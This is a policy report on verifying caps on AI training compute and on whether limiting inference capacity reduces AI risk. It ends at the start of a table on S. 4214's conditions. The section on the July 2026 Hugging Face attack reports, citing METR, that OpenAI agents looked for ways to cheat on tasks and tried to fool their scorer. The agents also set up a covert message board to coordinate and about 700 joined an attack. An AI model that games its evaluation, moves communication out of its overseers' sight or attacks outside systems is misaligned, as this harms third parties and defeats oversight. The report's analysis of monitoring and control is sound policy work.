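Colossus 2, the largest site in the catalog, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two days. An inspector could visit during the run, find no new construction or equipment, and correctly report that the owner was obeying the freeze.

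## Checking compliance with a training-compute cap

To enforce a cap, an inspector has to establish that every model a company discloses stayed below the limit and that the company trained no others. Permits and satellite images show neither, so the evidence has to come from the developer, its suppliers, the chips and the people who work with them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Status in the United States, early December 2026 |
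|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | What a company claims to have trained | State laws apply to models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Cloud providers' records | How much chip time a customer rented | Providers keep them for billing |
| Chip registry and location checks | Who has which chips, and where | No national registry; Nvidia tracks some chips abroad |
| Signed usage records | How much a chip has computed | Chips can prove their identity, but none has a tamper-proof meter |
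| Power and network measurement | Whether a site's activity fits its declared work | Power meters are standard; network monitors for this purpose are not ready |
| Sampled re-runs | Whether a declared run happened as described | Researchers have tested them on very small models |
| Inspectors | Whether the records match the hardware | None for training runs |
| Whistleblowers | Runs that a company concealed | California protects some AI employees |

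### What developers report

Before a training run, a developer can tell the government how many parameters and tokens it plans to use, on which chips and when. Afterwards it can report the actual totals. This adds little work, since the developer needs the same figures for its own planning. Developers can be penalized for false reports, so a cautious developer will check its numbers. But the government can't learn from these reports about a run that the developer left out.

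Existing laws go no further than this. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, and must document the computation it used. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and answers, and the trade publication Forkast reports that it has sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model, but testing the model's behavior won't establish how much computation went into it.

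California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law has the state count the FLOP, so developers work out for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold.

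President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, came slightly closer to a check because it required reports on large clusters as well as on training runs. The reporting thresholds were 10^20 FLOP per second for clusters and 10^26 FLOP for models. A cluster at the first threshold, running at 40 percent of top speed, can finish a training run at the second in about 29 days. If an owner reported a cluster but no run, an official could therefore have asked what the chips were doing, though the answer would still have come from the owner. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

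S. 2938, the 2025 evaluation bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the Secretary of Energy much better evidence of training compute. On request, a developer would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (its parameters). An official could then estimate the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, though only the company's records would show how many times the model went through the data. The bill doesn't require anyone to make this estimate.

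The bill's duty to hand over evidence applies only to developers of systems above 10^26 operations, so a company that falsely reported 9 × 10^25 could argue that the Secretary had no right to the evidence that would disprove its report. The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day, and that minimum is about a fifth of the $4.8 million a day it costs to rent 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. The bill would also give the Secretary 360 days to propose "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing, so its sponsors apparently didn't expect reports to be enough for long.

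The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies more on deterrence. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development for dangerous capabilities, and companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty". The summary doesn't explain how the agency would check a FLOP count. But a company that risked being dissolved might obey even if its chance of being caught was modest.

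### Rented chips and owned chips

For billing, cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A regulator can use these records to rule out most customers immediately. Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1.4 million hours of H100 time, which cost about $2.8 million. The regulator could ignore any customer who rented less than that from all providers combined.

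Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. Providers would not look at the customer's code or data. They would need to share the totals so that a customer could not avoid the limit by dividing its work among several providers. They would also have to find out who really owned each customer, as banks do.

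A bill doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or serving users. Software can often distinguish the two from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such software has recognized training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

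Google, Meta and xAI own many of their chips, so no outside company bills them for using them. A regulator would need a registry instead. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes registering chips at the factories that make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips as advanced as those used for AI training. Each chip would have a unique number, and its owner would report any sale or loss. Most large owners already track equipment this expensive, so the registry would mainly add paperwork. The regulator could use these records to calculate the most computation each company could have performed.

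Owners could move chips without updating the registry, so engineers have developed ways to check a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the server. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the method has been demonstrated on H100s. Its main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

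The chip industry has said different things in public and in private about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

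On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a site has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small share of the millions in use.

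Congress may soon require some form of tracking. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chair whose approval was needed had agreed to add Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, but it had not yet passed this one at the time of the report.

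The Chip Security Act would do little to enforce a domestic cap. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a House committee's March version, which covers chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it would not cover a chip that Nvidia sold to a data center in Virginia. The Commerce Department could also choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks, and Rehman objects that an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could prepare for them. The act might still help a future cap by giving companies experience with the technology. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* reports that the 2025 Senate version would also require the department to study "workload verification", or checking what a chip is being used for.

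### What the hardware can record

An H100 can already sign a statement proving that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running approved firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Cloud customers use this form of attestation to check that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent, but it doesn't prove how much training a chip has done.

The same chip has counters that track its arithmetic operations, memory use and communication with other chips. These counters, designed for debugging, are accessible through the firmware. Ansari considers them usable for regulating cooperative companies but weak against dishonest ones.

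Tamper-resistant meters exist only as designs. One design would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, using less than one percent of its area in total. Each circuit would count down from a licensed allowance of computation and block further work when the allowance ran out. Another design would put a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world and enclose both in a tamper-proof case. Ansari cites an estimate that meters like these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, most chips would lack one until the early 2030s. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the enclosed processor, which they think engineers could test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

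Even a perfect meter would count a chip's operations without showing which model they were for. To address this, Shavit proposes having the firmware occasionally copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The chip would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy, and any change to the copy would change the hash. An inspector who found the hash could later ask the developer for the matching copy and for records of how the model reached that state. The chip would have to stop briefly to make each copy, and thousands of other chips might have to wait for it.

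### Accounting for the chips' time

An inspector can also measure a data center's activity without relying on its chips. Power meters and sensors show roughly how hard the machines worked, and the company can be required to list what the machines were doing. The inspector then checks whether the unexplained time would have been enough for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

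The table below shows the share of a site's total 90-day chip time that a single training run would use, assuming the chips average 40 percent of their top speed.

| Site | Run of 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,300 H100s (about 20 MW) | 2% | 22% | Impossible in 90 days | Impossible in 90 days |
| 200,000 H100s | 0.2% | 1.6% | 16% | Impossible in 90 days |
| Equivalent of 1.5 million H100s (Colossus 2) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |

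At the largest sites, a high cap is much easier to check than a low one. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at Colossus 2, an inspector would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of the site's chip time. Power measurements are far less precise than that, because a chip's power use depends on the task and the efficiency of its software. Baker and colleagues list predicting that efficiency as an unsolved research problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the inspector could leave a tenth of the chip time unexplained and still be confident that no forbidden run had taken place.

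Network traffic is better than power use for telling training apart from answering users. Chips training a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters. One full set of updates for a 405-billion-parameter model is about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, while an answer to a user is a few kilobytes. Baker and colleagues suggest installing devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work the company has declared. Some versions could be added to existing data centers, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.

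A regulator could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the rest of the data center. Each group could answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. A single group of H100s would take about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, or seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

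This would suit a cap well because it would keep existing services running. But it would also stop a company from using those chips for medium-sized training runs that the law allows. Better methods of training over slow connections would make it less effective.

### Re-running part of a training run

An inspector could check whether a declared run happened as described by repeating all of it, but that would take as much compute as the original. Repeating a random sample takes much less.

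Suppose a developer under a cap of 10^25 FLOP declares a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. That comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer saved a copy of the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points, dividing the run into 1,000 segments of 10 billion tokens. Each copy takes about two terabytes, including the extra values needed to resume training.

The developer first files hashes of all the copies and of the training data, so it can't change them later without being detected. The inspector chooses 29 segments at random only after the hashes are filed. For each segment, the inspector loads the starting copy, trains it on the same data in the same order, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end of the segment. Small differences are normal because chips don't always round and add numbers the same way.

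If a tenth of the segments are false, the chance that none of the 29 is among them is

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047.

The inspector would catch the developer about 95 percent of the time. The re-run would take 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.9 percent of the original computation, and cost about $360,000. A government cluster of 1,000 H100s could do it in about a week.

If only one percent of the segments were false, the same sample would catch the developer about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require checking close to 300 segments, nearly a third of the run. If only one segment were false, the same sample would have a 2.9 percent chance of including it.

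The figure of 29 comes from Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, who tried the method with 10 segments. In theory, at most 35 percent of runs with a tenth of their training fabricated should have passed. In the experiments, 31 to 49 percent did, depending on the type of model. Runs that were half fabricated always failed. The researchers also tried to detect fabricated runs from summary statistics of the training alone, but this worked little better than chance, so segments had to be re-run.

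Nguyen and colleagues' largest models had about 500,000 parameters, so the model in the example is about 300,000 times bigger. They also tested only one way of fabricating a run, although earlier researchers had shown that false records can pass this kind of check. Their full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the checker trained a model of its own for comparison. That model helped them decide how large a difference to tolerate, and a regulator would need a way to set the tolerance with less computation.

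A company evading a cap would hide training it had done, whereas the cheaters in their experiments claimed training they had not done. The company would have to report too little training for such a good model, so at some point in its records the model would seem to improve too fast. An inspector could look for such jumps and re-run those segments as well as the random ones. The inspector could also use the hashes to check whether each segment started where the last one ended, and whether the final copy matched the model the company released.

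Reinforcement learning would be harder to check because the model writes training material as it goes, and the developer can't file that material in advance. The inspector would also need the software that set the tasks and scored the answers. For any kind of training, even a perfect re-run of a declared model would not show whether the company had trained a second model that it never declared.

### Inspectors and insiders

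Shavit uses the same kind of sampling to calculate how many chips inspectors would need to examine. He assumes that firmware saves a hash of the model on each chip about once every ten days. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s passes a limit of 10^25 FLOP and uses another 10^25 over the next 30 days. At full speed, this would take about 3,900 of its chips, and nearly all of them would store a hash from the illegal part of the run. An inspector who examined just over 60 of the 100,000 chips would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of those. Spreading the run over a year would involve fewer chips but give inspectors more months to find one.

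The number of inspections needed rises with the number of chips in a country and falls as the limit rises. With 10 million H100s and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, Shavit's method would take about 77,000 inspections a year. He assumes that one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, so 77 inspectors would be enough. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 770 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

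That estimate depends on firmware that chip owners have not installed. Until they do, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry, read the cluster's job records and ask employees what the machines are doing. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors' visits would be much more useful if they were unannounced.

Employees may be the best source of evidence about a training run that a company has left out of its records. Training a large model usually involves researchers, data specialists and the people who keep the cluster running, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but warn that the programs' success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A company could keep the team small so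 that fewer people know.

SB 53 protects employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, but it mainly covers staff who work on safety risks. An engineer who maintains a computing cluster might have to rely on ordinary employment law. S. 2938 contains no protection for whistleblowers.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports, is a possible model for Congress. The Senate passed it in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Whistleblowers would get confidentiality and protection from retaliation (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines (*US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports*, 2026). If S. 2938 offered the same share, someone who exposed a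 100-day violation could receive at least $10 million.

### Hidden chips and known ones

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by task. The proposals include 15 types of measure for controlling known chips, 11 for tracking new ones and eight for finding hidden ones. Seven proposals include inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only three include re-running declared work. Two proposals, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, include no measures for finding hidden chips.

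Koopmanschap and Barten also expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as the compute limit falls, since smaller and less visible sites could then exceed it. The other two tasks get more expensive but remain possible, because inspectors can monitor each known chip individually and new chips come from only a few factories. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

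Within a single country, subpoenas should work better than trying to recognize data centers from above. American investigators could start with Nvidia's sales records and follow the chips through server makers and resellers to the buyers. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a year takes about 800 H100s, which would probably cost more than $20 million. Such a purchase would leave invoices, insurance papers and tax records, so a company hiding the chips would need its suppliers to lie as well.

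At a cap of 10^25, known chips would more likely be the weak point inside the United States. A company wouldn't need a secret data center if it could hide a training run in 0.2 percent of the chip time at Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about controlling known chips partly because a government could, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole site. Cutting the power would work, but it would also shut down the services that a cap is supposed to leave running.

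Their finding becomes more relevant at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which about 80 H100s could reach in a year. Eighty chips fit in ten servers, and an organization could buy them secondhand in small batches. Investigators could still trace many of them, but they would have to check far more owners, with far fewer records on each. They would also have trouble getting records from a foreign company that trained its models abroad.

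### Trade secrets and ordinary users

The evidence that would show whether a company had obeyed a cap includes its model weights, training data and code, which are some of its most valuable secrets. A competitor with the weights could use the model without paying to train it, and the data and code would help it build the next one. If every developer had to give copies to one government office, that office would become an obvious target for spies.

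Shavit proposes re-running training on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The company would first give the government only hashes of its files. It would later load the files into the cluster, which would check them against the hashes, re-run the training and report whether the results matched. Inspectors would never see the files. Building a cluster that both sides trust is difficult between rival countries, but it should be easier for an American agency and an American company, which can settle disputes in court.

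Network monitors also raise a privacy problem, because the traffic inside a data center includes people's conversations with chatbots. A device that measured only the volume and timing of traffic would expose much less, but would give inspectors weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues warn that verification systems could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs them. They suggest limiting the systems to large-scale computing and requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action.

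Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Shavit argues that companies would accept a system that added one percent to training costs far more readily than one that added 20 percent. The cost of re-running 29 segments would fall toward the lower end of that range, not counting storage, inspectors and any slowdown from the firmware.

Compliance checks would barely affect ordinary users if the cap were high. Shavit's system leaves out consumer devices such as gaming computers, and under a 10^25 FLOP cap, whoever screens cloud bills could ignore anyone who spent less than about $2.8 million. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, and at that level a graduate student could trigger screening by renting about $2,800 of chip time.

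## Whether limiting inference capacity makes AI safer

If less inference means less danger, a construction freeze has an important advantage over a training-compute cap, because only the freeze would eventually limit inference.

The case for limiting inference capacity is that more inference lets more copies of a model act at once, lets each copy reason for longer, supplies the labor for automated AI research, and earns the revenue that pays for training.

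### Counting the copies

Many copies of a model can work at the same time as agents, meaning that each carries out a task with software tools instead of just answering a question. The number depends on the fleet, all the chips available to run the model:

simultaneous copies = fleet output in tokens per second ÷ tokens per second that one agent uses.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has figures for both. The researchers estimated how much text the world's roughly 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They assumed that 35 tokens per second was the slowest speed users would accept. The last column of the table applies their results to the 10,000 Blackwell chips that fit in a 20 MW site.

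| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second | Copies worldwide | Copies in a 20 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.7 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 500,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 41,000 |

The rows differ so much because the chips must read stored data about all the earlier text to generate each new token. Agents that write software usually fall in the lower two rows. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is a good deal smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a leading company could run fewer copies of its best model than the table suggests.

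Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at a time on its most-used internal platform. At 35 tokens per second each, they would generate about a million tokens per second. Even at the bottom row's rate, that would take only about 7,300 Blackwell chips and 15 MW, which is below the 20 MW threshold in S. 4214. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its computing power for inference and generated around 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 6 million agents at the same speed.

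A freeze would only slow the growth of these numbers. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

### Longer reasoning

A finished model can do harder tasks if it uses more computation on each one. It can write out intermediate steps and go back when one fails, or it can make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

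1 − (1 − p)^n.

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 60 attempts about 95 percent of the time. The user also needs a way to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer and much harder when it is to write a good legal brief.

In 2024 researchers at Stanford and other institutions gave an open model a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks and found that raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their results by up to 59 percent.

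A training-compute cap does nothing about these gains, and a construction freeze would do little. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, a budget of 100 million tokens costs at most $1,000, and many attackers would pay ten times that. Each doubling of the budget also tends to add about the same gain, so halving it would lose less than a third of what a tenfold increase had added.

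Epoch AI notes that current models fail at many tasks that people can do, however much inference the models use. For those tasks, the danger begins when someone builds a better model.

### Automated AI research on a fixed number of chips

AI companies increasingly use agents to develop their next models. AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An intelligence explosion would occur if AI researchers built better AI researchers, and those built still better ones, until years of progress took months or less.

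Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million people, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, if future models match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the about 500,000 tokens that models wrote in up to eight hours in a test on AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues treat those 500,000 tokens as one day's work for a person.

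In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether an intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is close to asking whether it could happen under a perfect freeze. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so AI has to improve fast enough to compensate. Tadepalli argues that two things must at least double each time the total research done so far doubles. One is efficiency, meaning the amount of research a chip can do on automated tasks. The other is the ceiling on research set by the tasks that only people can do. For research to accelerate, both must more than double.

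Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year and the research workforce at about 0.86. The ratio of the two means that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research, which barely meets one condition. The figure for the human ceiling, 3.45, easily meets the other. Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli varied the inputs across 200,000 simulations, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support one.

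Neither condition for accelerating progress includes the number of chips. In Tadepalli's model, halving the number of chips would slow progress by at most half, but it wouldn't change whether progress eventually accelerated. A freeze could still be valuable for the extra time it provided.

The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which might matter more than the chips that run the agents. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well extra research labor can replace extra computation. They found that labor is a good substitute if small experiments are informative enough. When they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra labor was almost useless without more computation. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since small experiments may reveal little about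 what works in the largest models, yet researchers have successfully predicted some results from very small ones.

If automated research requires increasingly large experiments, a construction freeze would slow it considerably. A training-compute cap would also slow it, and would do so sooner, because a very large experiment is usually a training run. If small experiments are enough, neither measure would stop the research. Uncertainty about how large experiments must be is therefore a weak reason to prefer the freeze.

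*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortage of human labor could also hold research back if agents can do only some of the work. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Tunguz, an investor writing about OpenAI's figures, calculates that a 40-fold rise in spending on computation bought three times as many hours of work. If extra agents are adding so little, removing some might not slow OpenAI much.

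Researchers also disagree about how much faster research labor must become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic has said it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes, which implies a gain of about 40 times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an AI safety researcher guesses that a speedup of about 5 times would be enough. Limiting agents would have a modest effect on AI progress if Anthropic is right, but could have a large effect soon if the researcher's much lower figure is right.

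### Doing more with the same chips

A fixed number of chips can run more copies of a model as inference methods improve. Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on a graduate-level science test, that better methods cut the inference computation needed for a given score by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If that rate continued, the chips in a perfect worldwide freeze could still run about 10 times as many copies of a model with today's ability after two years. Without a freeze, growth in the number of chips would raise that to about 120 times.

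The scarcity caused by a freeze might also speed up those improvements. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to raise prices and possibly lead companies to put more effort into serving models efficiently. This would be a serious drawback if Tadepalli is right, because efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli suggests that governments trying to slow AI should consider slowing efficiency first, and calculates that reducing its returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the baseline case.

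It's unclear how large this effect would be. AI companies already have a strong reason to make inference more efficient, since halving the compute it takes lets them serve twice as many customers with the same chips. Demand was also outgrowing supply without a freeze. Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing roughly tenfold a year, although that figure mixes large and small models. Efficiency research also needs experiments, which would compete for the same scarce chips. The risk is a reason not to rely on a freeze for long, but it doesn't show that a freeze would make matters worse overall.

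### The July attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about large groups of agents comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a program through a known flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they came to work together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood.

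Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat on them, agents found that they shared an internal software repository and could see traces of one another's downloads. On July 8 one agent set up a message board there by creating folders whose names contained messages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected OpenAI's scoring software to check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it. (METR understands that the software did not check this.) One agent coordinated much of this work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and METR concluded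 that its main purpose was to find out how the scoring software worked.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The number of copies therefore mattered, which supports the worry that many agents together can be more dangerous than one.

But a large company can run far more than 1,200 agents. At 35 tokens per second each, the agents would have written 42,000 tokens per second. Even at the slowest rate in the table, that takes about 290 Blackwell chips, which fit in four or five racks. None of the proposed freezes would leave OpenAI with so few chips. Separate repositories would have closed the agents' main channel of communication without reducing their number.

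A cap adopted that month would not have prevented the attack either, because the models already existed. An earlier cap might have, if it had kept OpenAI from training models able to carry out such an attack.

### Revenue, ordinary users and defenders

Limiting inference could reduce AI companies' sales, leaving them less money for training, but their revenue also depends on prices. A company that sells a trillion tokens a day at $10 per million earns $10 million a day. If a freeze kept its output the same while growing demand doubled the price, it would earn $20 million a day. A freeze could therefore make existing AI companies richer for a while, although they would have fewer new chips to spend the money on. They could still bid for chips that other firms own. According to a May 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the leading AI laboratories do not yet use most of the world's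 AI computing power.

A general limit on inference would mostly restrict ordinary and often useful work. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found in 2025 that people used its Claude models heavily for coding, along with office work, education and writing. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Google's AI services generate 130 million tokens per second, about 3,000 times the output of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident. Halving the world's inference would eliminate much ordinary use and still leave plenty of capacity for another group of agents that size.

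The market would not remove dangerous uses first, either. The fixed-capacity shortages described earlier suggest that those who can pay least usually lose access. At $10 per million tokens, the text written by 1,200 agents costs about $36,000 a day, not counting what they read. A tenfold price increase would probably stop a small-time criminal, but not a government or a well-funded gang. An AI company's own research agents might be the last to lose capacity.

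Everyday users might keep their access to AI. Epoch AI expects many of them to switch to smaller models, which are improving quickly. That would reduce the harm of a freeze, but it would also make dangerous tasks easier to run cheaply once small models could do them.

Defenders need inference too. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its investigation because people could not read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, even though they often found them unreliable. OpenAI donated the credits and let the investigators use its models at unusually high rates. Under a freeze, a company might give investigators less computing power.

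Monitoring a company's own agents should be more feasible, because models need much less hardware time to read text than to write it. In Epoch AI's example of a busy rack, writing a token takes about 12 times as much of the rack's time as reading one. A second model of the same size could therefore read everything an agent wrote in around a tenth of the rack time the agent took to write it, plus the time needed to write any analysis of its own. So a shortage of chips wouldn't make monitoring impossible. The larger risk is that companies would cut monitoring to serve more customers, and a law could prevent that by requiring them to monitor any agents they run.

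### Number or ability

Whether limiting inference helps depends on the danger. Some dangers grow steadily with the number of copies of a model running, while others require only one sufficiently capable model.

| Danger | Role of the number of copies | Role of one model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Help with designing a biological weapon | Small, since one long conversation could be enough | Decisive |
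| Breaking into computers | More copies can search more targets | Determines which defenses they can get past |
| Mass fraud or surveillance | Large, since each person targeted takes some inference | Modest, since fairly simple models may be good enough |
| Job losses | Large, since more copies can do more work | Determines which jobs are at risk |
| Escape from a developer's control | Small at first, since one copy can get out | Decisive at first, though copies that spread would need more chips |
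| Automated AI research | Determines the size of the workforce | Determines which tasks still need people |

A freeze is better suited to limiting fraud, surveillance and job losses than weapons advice. Even for those harms, it would limit only the total amount of AI use, so an employer that found AI cheaper than staff might keep using it while a school gave it up.

In research, the number of researchers and their ability can't fully replace each other. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A million copies of a weak model could be useless for the hardest parts of research, while a much better model could be dangerous with only a few thousand copies, which existing chips could easily run.

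The most extreme dangers are a reason to favor a training-compute cap over a construction freeze, because a cap directly limits the ability of new models, whereas a freeze does so only in the long run. But a cap leaves existing models in use, and those are capable enough to worry about. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tests could measure.

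### Narrower limits on inference

A government could restrict the riskiest inference without restricting all of it. For example, it could limit how much a company may use its own AI for AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data center operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. They also suggest limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period.

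A limit on internal use would have to be strict to matter. A thousand agents each writing 35 tokens per second around the clock produce about 3 billion tokens a day. If the agents match human experts and a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that equals the work of about 6,000 people. The law should therefore limit tokens as well as agents, and adjust the limit as models get more done with each token.

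The hardest part would be deciding what counts as AI research. An engineer who uses an agent to make a chatbot run faster is improving a product, but the same change lets the company run more research agents. A company could also move its research to a contractor and call it ordinary customer use. To make evasion harder, regulators could limit all internal use of the most capable models except monitoring and repairs. They would need records showing how a company divides its chips among training, experiments, research agents and customers. Chan and colleagues call for similar information about how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, because it would also help show how close an intelligence explosion might be. But they warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favored.

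Regulators could also limit what large groups of agents can do. Chan and colleagues propose running some tests on computers with no outside connection. After July, it would also make sense to require separate software repositories and a person's approval for any test with more than a few hundred agents. OpenAI's own September pause went further, since it covered tool use by its most capable models. A rule for cloud customers might require extra checks on anyone running thousands of agents at once, which few ordinary users do.

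Rules like these would work best for models that stay on their developers' servers. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model privately, and open models are only four months behind the best closed ones, according to an Epoch AI headline from May 2026. Running 1,200 Kimi K2.6 agents would take only a few racks, which a freeze would not prevent and satellites would not find.

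## When each pause would end

Most of the proposed conditions for lifting a construction freeze concern electricity, land and jobs, while the conditions for lifting a training-compute cap concern AI itself. S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill to freeze construction, has conditions of both kinds. Its freeze would last until Congress passed laws that "ensure" seven things and expressly end the freeze.

### The eight conditions in S. 4214

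| Condition | About AI safety? | Could anyone judge it met? |
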